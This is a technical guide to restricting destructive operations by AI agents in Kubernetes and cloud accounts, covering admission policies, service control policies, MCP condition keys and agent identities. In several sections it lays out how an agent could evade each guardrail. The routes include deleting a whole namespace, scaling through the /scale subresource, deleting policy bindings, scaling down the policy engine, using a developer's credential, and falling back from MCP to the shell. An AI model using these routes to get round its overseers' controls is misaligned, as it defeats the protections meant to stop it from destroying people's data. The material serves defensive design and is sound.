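The policy has no effect until an administrator creates a second object, called a binding. A binding can reject requests that fail the policy, return a warning or record the failures in the audit log. Podala Narasimha's binding rejects and records failing requests in every namespace, although the paper's table of permissions denies deletion outright only in production and allows it with approval elsewhere. A company that runs test and production software in one cluster could match the table by limiting the binding to namespaces with a production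 label.

Suppose the agent "ops-agent" holds cluster-admin by mistake. Its first four requests below all pass RBAC, as does the developer's:

| Request | What settles it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale the checkout Deployment in "shop" from 6 replicas to 3 | All three validations are true | Succeeds |
| Edit that Deployment to have 0 replicas | Validation 3 | Rejected |
| Delete that Deployment | Validation 2 | Rejected |
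| Edit the Deployment in "kube-system" that runs the cluster's DNS | Validation 1 | Rejected |
| Delete the checkout Deployment, using a developer's credential | The match condition is false | Succeeds |

Administrators can write the message that accompanies each refusal, and an agent may act on it. The paper's message for the second validation is "agents may not delete workloads; open a GitOps PR instead". GitOps means keeping the cluster's desired configuration in a code repository, from which a tool such as Argo CD or Flux applies it. The message directs the agent to propose a change that a person can review, whereas an AWS refusal only identifies the policy that blocked the call. The policy doesn't apply to the GitOps tool's account, so it is then up to the reviewer to stop a harmful deletion.

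### What gets past the policy

The third validation may not stop the most ordinary way of scaling to zero. A scaling command doesn't send a Deployment. As an engineer at Red Hat noted about a similar policy, it sends a small Scale object, so the expression has to work for that too. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Scale* doesn't mark the object's replicas field as required, and Kubernetes often drops optional numbers that equal zero when it converts an object. If it does so here, a request for zero replicas looks like one with no number, and the policy accepts it. Anyone adopting the policy should test this case. A separate policy that matches only the two "/scale" entries can require the number explicitly:

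```yaml
- expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0"
```

An agent with cluster-admin could also bypass the policy by deleting the whole "shop" namespace, which would remove every application in it with one call. The policy doesn't check that request because its resource rules don't list namespaces. Kubernetes then deletes everything inside, including the checkout Deployment, but the match condition is false for those deletions because a system controller makes them using its own service account. To prevent this, the company needs a policy that also matches namespace deletions.

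The policy leaves out many other types of object. An agent could delete the Service that directs traffic to the checkout pods, or a persistent volume claim, which reserves storage and whose deletion can destroy the stored data. It could also change how an application scales. In version 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) turned on scaling to zero by default for the HorizontalPodAutoscaler, the built-in component that adjusts the number of replicas to demand. The feature works for workloads scaled on measures such as queue length. If an agent sets the minimum to 0 and picks a measure that stays low, the autoscaler uses its own account to shut the application down. A thorough rule therefore has to cover many types of object. The example limit on replicas in KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, documentation for an autoscaling add-on, covers KEDA's own objects, HorizontalPodAutoscalers, Deployments and ReplicaSets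 (the objects through which Deployments manage pods).

A permitted change to a listed object can still do damage. The agent could cut a Deployment from 50 replicas to 1, or switch it to a version of the program that doesn't start. CEL expressions can compare the new object with the old one, so the policy could block the replica cut, for example by rejecting any change that removes more than half of the replicas.

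The last row of the table shows the widest gap. When a coding assistant runs with a developer's credential, its requests carry the developer's username, so the API server skips the policy. The policy still applies if an agent bypasses its approved tools and calls the API server with a stolen token, as Podala Narasimha points out, but only if the token belongs to an account in the "agents" namespace.

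The paper's own design has the same problem. Its agents can't reach the API server, so they send requests through a gateway to tool servers. These run in another namespace under their own service accounts, which the policy as written doesn't match. The paper also suggests that an agent acting for a person could use impersonation, a Kubernetes feature that lets one account make requests as another. RBAC then sensibly limits the agent to the person's permissions, but admission also receives the person's username, so the agent-only condition is false. The paper says elsewhere that its policies should match "agent and tool identities", but a company copying the listing would have to add the tool servers' accounts itself.

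Removing the match condition would cover all these callers, but it would also stop engineers, the GitOps tool and Kubernetes' own controllers from deleting Deployments.

### Built-in policies, Gatekeeper and Kyverno

OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno are open-source policy engines that many companies adopted before Kubernetes had built-in policies. (OPA is Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy program.)

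| | ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Gatekeeper | Kyverno |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where it runs | Inside the API server | In its own pods | In its own pods |
| Main rule language | CEL | Rego, OPA's own language | YAML, the format of most Kubernetes files, or CEL |
| If its pods stop | No pods of its own | The failure setting decides | The failure setting decides |

All three can express the rules above. Podala Narasimha recommends the engines when a company needs richer policy libraries. For example, Kyverno's ready-made *Restrict Scale* policy handles the "/scale" problem by limiting replicas both when someone creates a Deployment and when someone scales it. For a few short rules against destructive changes, the built-in policy is the better choice because the cluster doesn't depend on another program to enforce them.

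Moving from an engine to built-in policies can leave some resources unchecked. Kyverno's older policy format, ClusterPolicy, is heading for deprecation, and Kubo's *Is the CEL Rewrite of Your Policy Really the Same?* (2026) describes teams that rewrote their policies in CEL and found that Kubernetes silently skipped validation for certain types of resource. This happened because the rules produced runtime errors and the failure setting let the requests through. For example, a rule that looks for containers where a Pod lists them will produce an error on a Deployment, which lists them one level deeper. If the failure setting is "Ignore", Kubernetes accepts the Deployment unchecked. If it is "Fail", nobody can create a Deployment, which is disruptive but will at least be noticed.

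### When a webhook doesn't answer

The API server calls Gatekeeper and Kyverno through webhooks, sending the request's contents to the engine over the network and waiting for a decision. An administrator has to choose what happens if the engine is down or too slow. SUSE's *Custom Resource Definitions (CRD)*, which documents another policy engine, lists the same two options that built-in policies have, "Fail" and "Ignore". Here they cover timeouts as well as errors.

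With "Fail", an outage of the policy engine blocks every change the webhook matches. Running pods continue, but Kubernetes can't replace a crashed one if the webhook checks new pods, and engineers can't deploy a repair. If the webhook also checks the engine's own pods, Kubernetes may be unable to restart the engine, and someone has to remove the webhook's configuration by hand. KEP-5793 describes a worse case, in which a webhook intercepts the requests the cluster uses for its own authentication and authorization and locks everyone out. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes has exempted those requests from webhooks by default.

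A webhook can cause problems even when its server is running. Red Hat's *HPA/oc scale and DeploymenConfig is not working* describes a bug in the API server of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Adding a webhook for scaling requests made it impossible to scale the affected applications.

With "Ignore", engineers can keep working while the policy engine is down, but its policies aren't enforced. A deletion that the engine has just refused may succeed when an agent retries it a minute later. The agent might even cause the outage. Gatekeeper and Kyverno usually run as Deployments in their own namespaces, so an agent with write access there could scale the engine down while looking for unused capacity. The first validation in Podala Narasimha's policy wouldn't prevent this because the names of those namespaces don't start with "kube-".

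Companies can choose different failure settings for agents and engineers. Webhooks also accept match conditions, so an administrator can create one that checks only agents' requests and set it to "Fail". An outage then stops the agents but not the engineers, which is usually acceptable because an agent's work can wait. For the few rules that must always hold, companies can use built-in policies, which don't need a separate webhook server. InfoQ (2026) reports that built-in policies can now change objects too, a feature that became generally available in Kubernetes 1.36.

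### Reads, and people who can edit the policies

Admission controllers apply to requests that create, change or delete objects, and to some special requests such as connecting to a pod. Kubernetes documents that reads bypass admission, so the controllers can't block them. An agent with permission to read Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and tokens, can therefore collect credentials however strict the admission policies are. If one of these belongs to an account outside the "agents" namespace, the agent can also use it to avoid the agent-only policy. Only RBAC can stop the agent from reading Secrets. Podala Narasimha gives agents roles that don't let them access Secrets, run commands inside pods, create service account tokens or edit RBAC.

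Admission controllers also can only block requests sent to the cluster's API server. An agent with a sufficiently permissive cloud credential can delete the whole cluster through the provider's control plane, which bypasses that server. Blocking the deletion requires a cloud guardrail, such as a service control policy (SCP) on AWS.

The policies are objects in the cluster, so anyone with the right RBAC permissions can change or delete them. Ordinary admission policies can't prevent this, because Kubernetes exempts policies and bindings from them, much as AWS exempts the management account from SCPs. The exemption lets an administrator remove a faulty policy that would otherwise block attempts to fix it. But it also lets an agent with cluster-admin delete the binding and then the Deployment that the policy protected, just as an Azure Owner can remove a lock. Agents' roles should therefore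 exclude all writes to `admissionregistration.k8s.io`, the API group that contains policies and bindings.

### Policies loaded from server files

Kubernetes is building stronger protection that doesn't depend on RBAC. Its *Manifest-Based Admission Control* describes policies that the API server loads from files on its own disk. Nobody, even with cluster-admin rights, can see, change or delete these policies through the Kubernetes API. The policies take effect before the server accepts its first request and keep working if etcd is unavailable.

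Kubernetes (2026) announced an alpha version of the feature in May 2026 as part of version 1.36. The feature reached beta in version 1.37 in August. Under the beta plan, it is on by default but does nothing until an operator supplies files. Version 1.37 was still the latest release in late November, when Kubernetes (2026) previewed version 1.38. The design proposal requires feedback from at least two production users and stable use over at least two releases before the feature becomes generally available.

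A file-based policy can also protect ordinary policies. The documentation's example rejects requests to change or delete admission policies, bindings and webhook configurations that carry a "protected" label. It checks the label on the stored object, not on the proposed new version, so an agent can't remove the label and then delete the policy. The policy's binding needs the label too, because deleting the binding would switch the policy off.

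Policies loaded from a file can't refer to other objects in the cluster, for instance to look up a limit that varies by namespace. Podala Narasimha's policy doesn't need to, so a company could move it to a file by changing little more than the names of the policy and its binding, which must end in ".static.k8s.io". A mistake in the file is more serious than one in an ordinary policy because the API server won't start if the file is invalid. If the file becomes invalid while the server is running, the server keeps using the last valid version.

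The protection depends on keeping agents from changing the files on those disks. On a cluster that a company runs itself, an agent that can start a privileged pod on a control plane machine may be able to edit the files, so the policies should also forbid starting such pods. On managed services such as Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE, the provider runs the API server, so customers can use the feature only if the provider lets them supply the files.

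### One policy on many clusters

Kubernetes has no organization tree where an administrator can set a rule once for every cluster to inherit. Each cluster has its own API server and policies. The usual substitute is to keep the policies in one repository and have a GitOps tool apply them to every cluster. Podala Narasimha suggests a single repository even for companies that use several clouds, because the admission rules are the same on EKS, AKS and GKE and only details such as network settings and identity bindings differ.

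On Azure, a company can also use Azure Policy to send rules to the AKS clusters within the scope of a policy assignment. The AKS version of Azure Policy is based on Gatekeeper. Google offers a comparable product for GKE called Policy Controller.

A GitOps tool can restore a policy that an agent deletes, but the policy isn't enforced until the tool restores it, and a new cluster has no protection until the tool first runs. KEP-5793 gives these two gaps as reasons why such tools can't replace file-based policies.

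API servers don't share file-based policies, so a company with 20 clusters and three API servers in each has to keep 60 copies identical, using configuration software such as Ansible or Puppet. Each server publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its files, that makes a mismatch easy to detect. A mismatch is worth an alert because if one of a cluster's three servers lacks the rule forbidding a deletion, an agent that keeps retrying the deletion may eventually reach that server and succeed.

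## Rules that bind agents but not people

A service control policy (SCP) that blocks every deletion also stops engineers from removing test databases, deleting old files and shutting down services that nobody uses. Many companies would rather let staff delete files but not let agents do so, even when both use the same role.

A cloud can apply a rule to agents but not people only if the request or the principal carries a mark showing that an agent is involved. How far a company can rely on the mark depends on who sets it and whether the caller could change it.

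| Mark | Who sets it | Could the caller alter it? | Which calls lack it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS's MCP condition keys | AWS's managed MCP servers | No | Calls that don't go through those servers |
| Session tags | The company's own MCP server, when it assumes a role | Yes, if the caller can change the server's code | Calls made with any other credential |
| Agent identity on Google Cloud | Google Cloud, for agents on its own platforms | No | Calls made as a person or a service account |

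A fourth option, checking the client program's name with the AWS policy key aws:UserAgent, is unreliable because the caller supplies that name. AWS warns in its reference on condition keys that unauthorized parties can send any value they choose.

### Condition keys that AWS adds

AWS runs a general MCP server and specialized ones, such as for its container services EKS and ECS. These servers add two condition keys to every call they forward. The key aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true if the call came through any of them, and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP contains that server's name, such as "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com".

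According to the user guide for the general AWS server, the server adds the keys before it forwards a request, so callers can't forge them.

AWS offers an SCP to companies that want to shut out its managed MCP servers altogether. Its only statement amounts to this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  },
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*"
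}
```

Suppose the company attaches this SCP to the root of its organization, and a developer with AdministratorAccess in a member account starts a coding agent.

| Request | aws:ViaAWSMCPService | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent lists databases through the general AWS server | True | Fails |
| The agent deletes a cluster through the EKS server | True | Fails |
| The developer deletes a database from the command line | Missing | Succeeds |
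| The agent runs the same command in a shell | Missing | Succeeds |

The SCP blocks reading as well as deletion. A company that wants agents to inspect resources can replace the asterisk after "Action" with a list of destructive calls, such as s3:DeleteObject and s3:DeleteBucket. Either way, agents should be able to search AWS's documentation through the server, since AWS doesn't require credentials for that.

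A rule can also target one server by name. One example in the user guide denies S3 deletions only when they come through "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com", so it doesn't cover agents that use a different AWS server. For a general ban, aws:ViaAWSMCPService is safer because it also covers servers that AWS launches later.

Where the company attaches the rule also matters. Since June 2026, an agent using the general server can name a different profile for each command (AWS, 2026). A profile is a saved setting that selects an account and a role. If the company has attached its deny only to the developer's usual role, the rule doesn't apply when the agent picks a profile with a different role. An SCP at the root covers whichever role the agent picks in the member accounts. AWS advises companies that prefer a resource control policy to check first that the service supports these keys in such policies.

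The reference entries for the keys describe only the MCP server's own call to a service. They don't specify whether the keys are still present if that service then calls another on the developer's behalf. For example, if an agent asks CloudFormation to delete a group of resources that includes a database, a rule that denies only the database deletion might not take effect. A cautious rule would also deny the request to CloudFormation.

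While the general server was in preview, a company could keep agents out by denying the server's own IAM actions, such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp. AWS has since retired those actions and warns on its troubleshooting page that denying them no longer blocks anything. A policy from that period may still be attached and look correct, so companies should search their policies for "aws-mcp:" and switch to the new keys. They should also avoid the similarly named aws:IsMcpServiceAction, which doesn't cover the calls that an MCP server makes to other services.

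In the logs, the MCP server's name serves the same purpose as the keys, because CloudTrail records it as the source of each call. But AWS classifies these calls as data events, which CloudTrail captures only if the company has turned on data event logging. Without it, the company might have no CloudTrail record of an agent deleting a database through MCP.

### When a key is missing

A call that a person makes directly doesn't have the key aws:CalledViaAWSMCP, so an agent-only rule depends on how AWS treats a missing key. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an ordinary test for a value is false if the key is missing, while a negated test is true. Adding "IfExists" to an operator makes the test true if the key is missing. The Null operator checks only whether the key is present.

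| Test | Call through the EKS server | Call through the general server | Direct call, key missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StringEquals "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" | True | False | False |
| StringNotEquals "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" | False | True | True |
| StringEqualsIfExists "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" | True | False | True |
| Null "true" | False | False | True |

AWS itself seems to have made a mistake with the second row. In its March 2026 post introducing the keys, AWS wanted agents to manage EKS only through the EKS server and not through the general one. The policy allowed EKS actions through the EKS server and then added a statement named "DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP", which amounts to this:

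```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" }
  },
  "Action": "eks:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The statement's name refers to other MCP servers, but the condition is also true for an engineer who doesn't use MCP. Under AWS's rule, the policy would therefore deny that engineer every EKS action, and no grant could restore that access.

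A later post by AWS has the same example with a second test in the condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
  "StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Both tests must now be true for the deny to apply, and the first one is never true for a direct call.

| Who calls EKS, and how | March version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
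| An agent, through the EKS server | Not denied | Not denied |
| An agent, through the general server | Denied | Denied |
| An engineer, from the command line | Denied | Not denied |
| An agent, from the command line | Denied | Not denied |

The later version is right for a role that people and agents share. The March version could be useful on a role that only an agent uses, because it would confine the role's EKS work to one MCP server and block direct calls. These results follow from AWS's documentation, and a company should test them on an account where a lockout would do no harm.

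The documentation is less clear about whether aws:ViaAWSMCPService is present on direct calls. Its reference entry describes the key as false on direct calls, but also lists it as available only when an MCP server makes the request. The later post also describes it as missing on direct calls. This doesn't affect a rule that tests for "true", such as the SCP above. It could affect a grant that lets people delete files only when the key is "false", because if the key is missing, the test fails and the grant doesn't apply. With BoolIfExists, the test for "false" passes on direct calls whether the key is false or missing.

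### Session tags from a company's own server

AWS doesn't add these keys to calls from an MCP server that a company runs itself, even if the company downloaded the server's code from AWS. The company can instead change the code so that the server assumes a role and attaches tags to the session. AWS's sample sets a tag called AccessType to "AI", and a policy can then deny deletions under this condition:

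```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/AccessType": "AI" }
}
```

The tag stays on the session until the session expires, so it covers every call made with those temporary credentials, whichever program makes the call. AWS's own keys mark individual calls instead.

The weakness is that the program assuming the role chooses the tags. AWS notes that a company therefore has to trust that nobody has modified the server's code. That assumption is reasonable if the server runs on a locked-down machine, but less so on a developer's laptop, where the agent may be able to edit files.

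The deny also fails when the tag is missing. If one copy of the server runs old code that sets no tags, the condition is false and its agents can delete whatever the role permits. AWS tells companies to check that every copy applies the tags. A company can also write the role's trust policy so that AWS refuses to start a session unless the request includes the AccessType tag with the value "AI". This protects only that role, and the agent may still have access to others.

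A server can pass a session policy and session tags in the same request. The session policy limits what the agent can do, while a tag lets other administrators in the company write their own rules for agents. The owner of a bucket, for example, could refuse deletions from any session with that tag, even if the session policy is too broad.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Google Cloud can give an agent its own type of identity, separate from those used for people and service accounts. Hemrajani says these identities are provisioned automatically and based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. At the time of the 2026 Cloud Next conference, they were generally available for agents on Google's Agent Runtime and in preview for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

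Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* explains that each identity corresponds to the resource where the agent is hosted. Google Cloud's *Principal identifiers* gives the form for writing one in a policy:

```text
principal://TRUST_DOMAIN/resources/SERVICE/RESOURCE_PATH
```

In the page's example for Agent Runtime, the trust domain contains the organization's number, and the resource path contains the project, the region and the agent's name. An administrator can block only this agent from deleting projects by putting the whole identifier in the "deniedPrincipals" field of a deny rule. According to Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, a rule can also name all the agent identities in a trust domain. This is safer for a general ban because it covers agents created later.

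Google Cloud issues the agent's identity, so the agent can't choose its own. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a Google-managed policy protects the agent's credentials by default. The policy ties them to mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are with certificates. This should make a copied credential much harder to use elsewhere.

A deny rule on an agent identity applies to every call the agent makes under that identity, whether through an MCP tool or a script. It doesn't apply to a coding assistant that runs on a laptop with the developer's login, because the assistant's calls to Google Cloud then carry only the developer's identity.

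On AWS, a company can get a similar effect today by giving agents their own roles. The condition key aws:PrincipalArn is present on every signed request and contains the identifier of the caller's role. If the company creates all its agents' roles under the path "agents/", an SCP can deny destructive actions to just those roles:

```json
"Condition": {
  "ArnLike": {
    "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agents/*"
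  }
}
```

This rule, like one on Google's agent identities, applies whichever route the agent takes. It works only if administrators create the roles under the right path and developers start their agents with those roles.

### Google's rule against tools that can write

Google Cloud also lets administrators write rules about the MCP tool an agent is trying to use. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a deny policy whose rule amounts to this:

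```json
{
  "denialCondition": {
    "expression": "api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false"
  },
  "deniedPermissions": ["mcp.googleapis.com/tools.call"],
  "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"]
}
```

The rule applies to everyone but denies only the permission to call MCP tools. An engineer can therefore still delete a database in Google Cloud's web console, but an agent using that engineer's login can't delete it with an MCP tool.

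The condition checks whether the tool is marked as read-only. The "false" in parentheses is the default when there is no mark, so the rule treats an unmarked tool as one that can write and blocks it. AWS's SCP does the opposite and lets a request through when the key is missing. If Google adds a new tool for deleting resources, the rule blocks it from the start unless somebody has wrongly marked it as read-only.

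The mark describes the tool rather than the caller, so an agent can't change it by switching credentials. Rules can also test the tool's name, the service it belongs to and the OAuth client ID, which identifies the application making the request. A company could use the client ID to block one coding assistant without blocking others.

Google documents several limits:

- These attributes work only with the permission to call MCP tools. A company can't write a rule that denies the permission to delete projects only when the request comes through MCP.
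- A condition can't combine them with resource tags. To restrict agents only in production, the company has to attach the policy to the production projects or their folder.
- They can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that manages projects and folders. An ordinary deny rule on deleting projects is still necessary.
- Administrators have to use the command line for rules that test a tool's name or service, because the web console doesn't offer those attributes.
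- Allow policies don't support the client ID, so a company can use it to block an application but not to grant access to one.

The rule also permits or blocks each tool as a whole, so if one tool both creates and deletes files, the company can't use the rule to allow only creation. An ordinary deny rule on the permission to delete files can block the deletions, but it applies to people too unless it names only agent identities.

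### Calls that don't go through MCP

The main limit of AWS's keys, which AWS acknowledges, is that they mark only requests that go through its MCP servers. Requests from a command or script that a coding assistant runs in a shell carry neither these keys nor the session tags from a company's own server. AWS calls this a "scope boundary" and says the keys work as designed. Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have* recommends the SCP for managed MCP servers but also cautions that it doesn't constrain an agent with direct command-line access.

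An agent may take the direct route without trying to avoid a rule. AWS publishes "skills", packages of instructions that teach agents particular tasks. Each one includes instructions that work with both the AWS command line and the MCP server. If the SCP blocks an agent's MCP calls, the agent may switch to the command line as a normal alternative. AWS also offers a file of standing instructions that tells agents to prefer the MCP server, but IAM does not enforce this preference.

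AWS addresses this with controls that don't depend on the route. If the role has no permission to delete files, the agent can't delete them through MCP or a shell. Permission boundaries and SCPs also apply to both routes, as long as their conditions don't test for the MCP keys. If the agent and the developer share a role, though, these limits restrict the developer too. The MCP keys can then help prevent mistakes made through MCP, but a company that needs a firm limit on agents alone has to give them separate roles and prevent them from accessing the developers' credentials.

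AWS also suggests limiting the agent's tools. A company that builds its own agent can leave out the shell and code execution, so the agent can reach AWS only through an MCP server. Google's Agent Gateway takes a related approach by routing agents' connections through a point that can enforce policy. Removing the shell suits an agent with a narrow job, such as reporting on storage costs, but is much less practical for a coding assistant, which needs a shell to run tests and build software.

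The sign-in method can also help. AWS now lets many coding assistants connect to its general MCP server with OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. After the developer approves the connection in a browser, the assistant receives a token that works only with that server. The token contains encrypted AWS credentials that the assistant can't read. If the assistant had no other AWS credentials, it would have to make every authenticated call through the server, so every such call would include the MCP keys. It also couldn't switch between profiles, because AWS doesn't support that with OAuth. This protection fails if the laptop also has ordinary AWS credentials that the assistant can use.

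Administrators can also use OAuth to stop one misbehaving agent by revoking its refresh token. The agent then can't get new access tokens, but an existing one can work for up to an hour. For a faster cutoff, AWS recommends a policy that denies requests from the affected sign-in session, using the condition key aws:SignInSessionArn. An assistant's connection can reuse a session the developer already has open, so the policy may also interrupt the developer's own work.

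## Writing and testing rules against destructive operations

Whether a guardrail applies only to agents or to everyone, its author has to pick the actions it blocks individually or by a pattern in their names, because AWS has no category for destructive actions. For example, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon RDS* gives deleting a database and taking a snapshot of one the same access level, "Write".

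### Deny lists and allow lists

The RDS page lists 21 actions that start with "Delete". Some destroy data, such as those for clusters, snapshots and automated backups. Others remove things that an engineer can easily recreate, such as an event subscription. A deny list that names only DeleteDBInstance and DeleteDBCluster leaves snapshots and backups unprotected. A list written before RDS had shard groups would also omit DeleteDBShardGroup. The pattern rds:Delete* covers all 21 actions and any later ones with the same prefix, but it also blocks the harmless ones. It does not cover BacktrackDBCluster, which rewinds a cluster to an earlier time.

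If U is every action that AWS offers, a deny list D permits U − D and an allow list A permits only A. As U grows, the deny list permits more and the allow list doesn't. Wildcards complicate this:

| Design | What happens to a new action | Typical cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny named actions | Permitted until someone adds it | An unnoticed gap |
| Deny a pattern | Blocked if its name matches | Some harmless work fails |
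| Allow named actions | Blocked until someone adds it | Teams wait for a policy change |
| Allow whole services | Permitted in a listed service, blocked in a new one | Both |
| Deny everything except a list, using NotAction | Blocked until someone adds it | Teams wait for a policy change |

Towards the Cloud recommends deny lists for most organizations, because an allow list requires a change to the SCP for every new service a team wants. It suggests that companies with allow lists assign a team to follow AWS's announcements. The security firm Securosis also leans towards deny lists. Its *Give Your Account a Security Blanket with SCPs* points out that whoever writes an allow list has to understand every permission a workload needs, though it considers the effort worthwhile for some high-value accounts.

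The NotAction design can surprise people because it looks like a deny list. Gebala's *AWS Access Denied* includes it among the common traps because it denies each new AWS service until somebody updates the policy. AWS accepts that upkeep in some of its own SCPs. One statement in *Managed policies for your organization*, AWS's documentation for a new service in limited release, has more than a hundred exceptions.

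Whether a deny list or an allow list is better depends on how varied the restricted work is. An SCP over a production OU covers many teams, and nobody can list everything they will need, so a deny list is usually the only practical choice. An agent that restarts servers needs perhaps a dozen actions, so an allow list in its permission boundary takes little work to write. It also blocks destructive actions that nobody has thought of, and a company can use it alongside a deny list in the SCP.

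### Six kinds of destructive operation

An agent can destroy data without calling anything that has "delete" in its name. Sorting operations by their effect makes the omissions easier to find:

| Effect | Examples on AWS | Can an SCP catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a resource | rds:DeleteDBInstance, dynamodb:DeleteTable | Yes |
| Deleting or overwriting the data in it | s3:DeleteObjectVersion, s3:PutObject on an existing file, DROP TABLE in SQL | In S3, yes, but a plain deny on overwriting also blocks uploads; in SQL, no |
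| Scheduling the deletion of an encryption key | kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion | Yes |
| Setting data to expire | s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration, dynamodb:UpdateTimeToLive | Yes, but only at the moment someone sets the expiry |
| Switching off a protection | s3:PutBucketVersioning, rds:ModifyDBInstance | Yes, but often along with harmless changes |
| Editing the guardrail | organizations:DetachPolicy, organizations:LeaveOrganization | Yes in member accounts, no in the management account |

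The first row is the only one that Azure's denyAction policies are designed for.

Organization-level rules cannot block commands written in SQL, the language of database queries, because those commands go to the database and not to AWS. The training site AWS Fundamentals lists a single permission for logging in to an RDS database through IAM, rds-db:connect, in *AWS Amazon RDS IAM Authentication IAM Actions*. Denying it would stop the agent from reading as well as deleting, and would not affect logins with a database password. The database's own permissions have to limit SQL commands, with backups as the last resort.

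Deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and an administrator can cancel the deletion during that time. Applications can't use the key while deletion is pending, so their failures may alert the company before the loss is permanent.

Expiry rules are easy to miss because S3 or DynamoDB carries out the deletion later. An SCP can block only the call that sets the rule, and an agent may not need to make that call. If a bucket already has a rule that expires files tagged "temporary", an agent can get a file deleted by tagging it.

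A policy can single out the harmful version of a call only if AWS includes the details that distinguish it in the request's context. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* describes how to check this by looking up the action's condition keys in the reference pages and assuming that a policy can't test anything not listed. For instance, a policy can't forbid opening port 22 to the whole internet, because the relevant action has no condition key for ports.

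ModifyDBInstance fails the same check. An agent can use that call to turn off a database's deletion protection or its automated backups. The action has condition keys for storage size and database engine type, among others, but none for either protection, so an SCP has to block every modification or let the agent turn them off.

### A policy for production accounts

The following SCP covers all six effects as far as AWS permits. Its ban on destructive actions exempts one role, HumanDeletion, which people assume when they need to delete something. A second role, RoleAdmin, is exempt only from the statement that protects both roles from changes. The company attaches the SCP to the production OU and leaves FullAWSAccess in place.

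```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyPeopleDestroyData",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:Delete*",
        "rds:BacktrackDBCluster",
        "dynamodb:DeleteTable",
        "dynamodb:DeleteBackup",
        "s3:DeleteBucket",
        "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
        "ec2:TerminateInstances",
        "ec2:DeleteVolume",
        "ec2:DeleteSnapshot",
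        "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
        "kms:DeleteImportedKeyMaterial",
        "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration",
        "dynamodb:UpdateTimeToLive",
        "logs:PutRetentionPolicy",
        "s3:PutBucketVersioning",
        "dynamodb:UpdateContinuousBackups",
        "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
        "rds:ModifyDBCluster",
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail"
      ],
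      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/HumanDeletion"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ProtectExemptRole",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreateRole",
        "iam:UpdateRole",
        "iam:DeleteRole",
        "iam:PassRole",
        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy",
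        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DeleteRolePolicy",
        "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:*RolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:TagRole",
        "iam:UntagRole"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/protected/RoleAdmin"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "KeepAccountUnderPolicy",
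      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
        "organizations:AcceptHandshake",
        "account:CloseAccount"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement leaves out s3:DeleteObject and s3:PutObject because the web shop deletes and replaces files all day. It relies on versioning, an S3 setting that keeps old copies of files. With versioning on, an ordinary deletion only hides the file, and permanently removing a copy requires s3:DeleteObjectVersion. Without versioning, an ordinary deletion is final, so the company should turn versioning on in every bucket before it attaches the policy. For similar reasons, the statement permits deleting single DynamoDB records but protects the continuous backups from which the company could restore them.

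The last statement has no exceptions. AWS's managed SCPs include a similar statement that covers the action for accepting an invitation, which an account could use to move to another organization.

The entries that block changes to settings disrupt legitimate work the most. S3 uses the same permission for turning versioning on and off, so teams can't enable it on a new bucket without HumanDeletion. Blocking ModifyDBInstance also stops engineers from enlarging a database. It interferes with blue-green upgrades too, in which a company prepares an updated copy of a database and then switches to it, because AWS lists ModifyDBInstance among the permissions for the switch. A company that finds this too restrictive can move these entries to a separate statement that also exempts its deployment role, but this is reasonable only if agents can't change what the role deploys without a person's review.

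### Six requests by an agent with AdministratorAccess

Suppose an agent in a production account holds AdministratorAccess through a role other than the two exempt ones.

| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the database "mydatabase" | Fails |
| Update a CloudFormation template in a way that replaces the database | CloudFormation creates a new database but can't delete the old one |
| Set a group of web servers to zero machines | Succeeds, and AWS terminates the servers |
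| Make every file in a bucket expire after one day | Fails |
| Run DROP TABLE with a database password | Succeeds |
| Change HumanDeletion's trust policy to admit the agent | Fails |

The first and fourth requests match entries in OnlyPeopleDestroyData. The fifth never reaches AWS's permission check, and the sixth runs into ProtectExemptRole.

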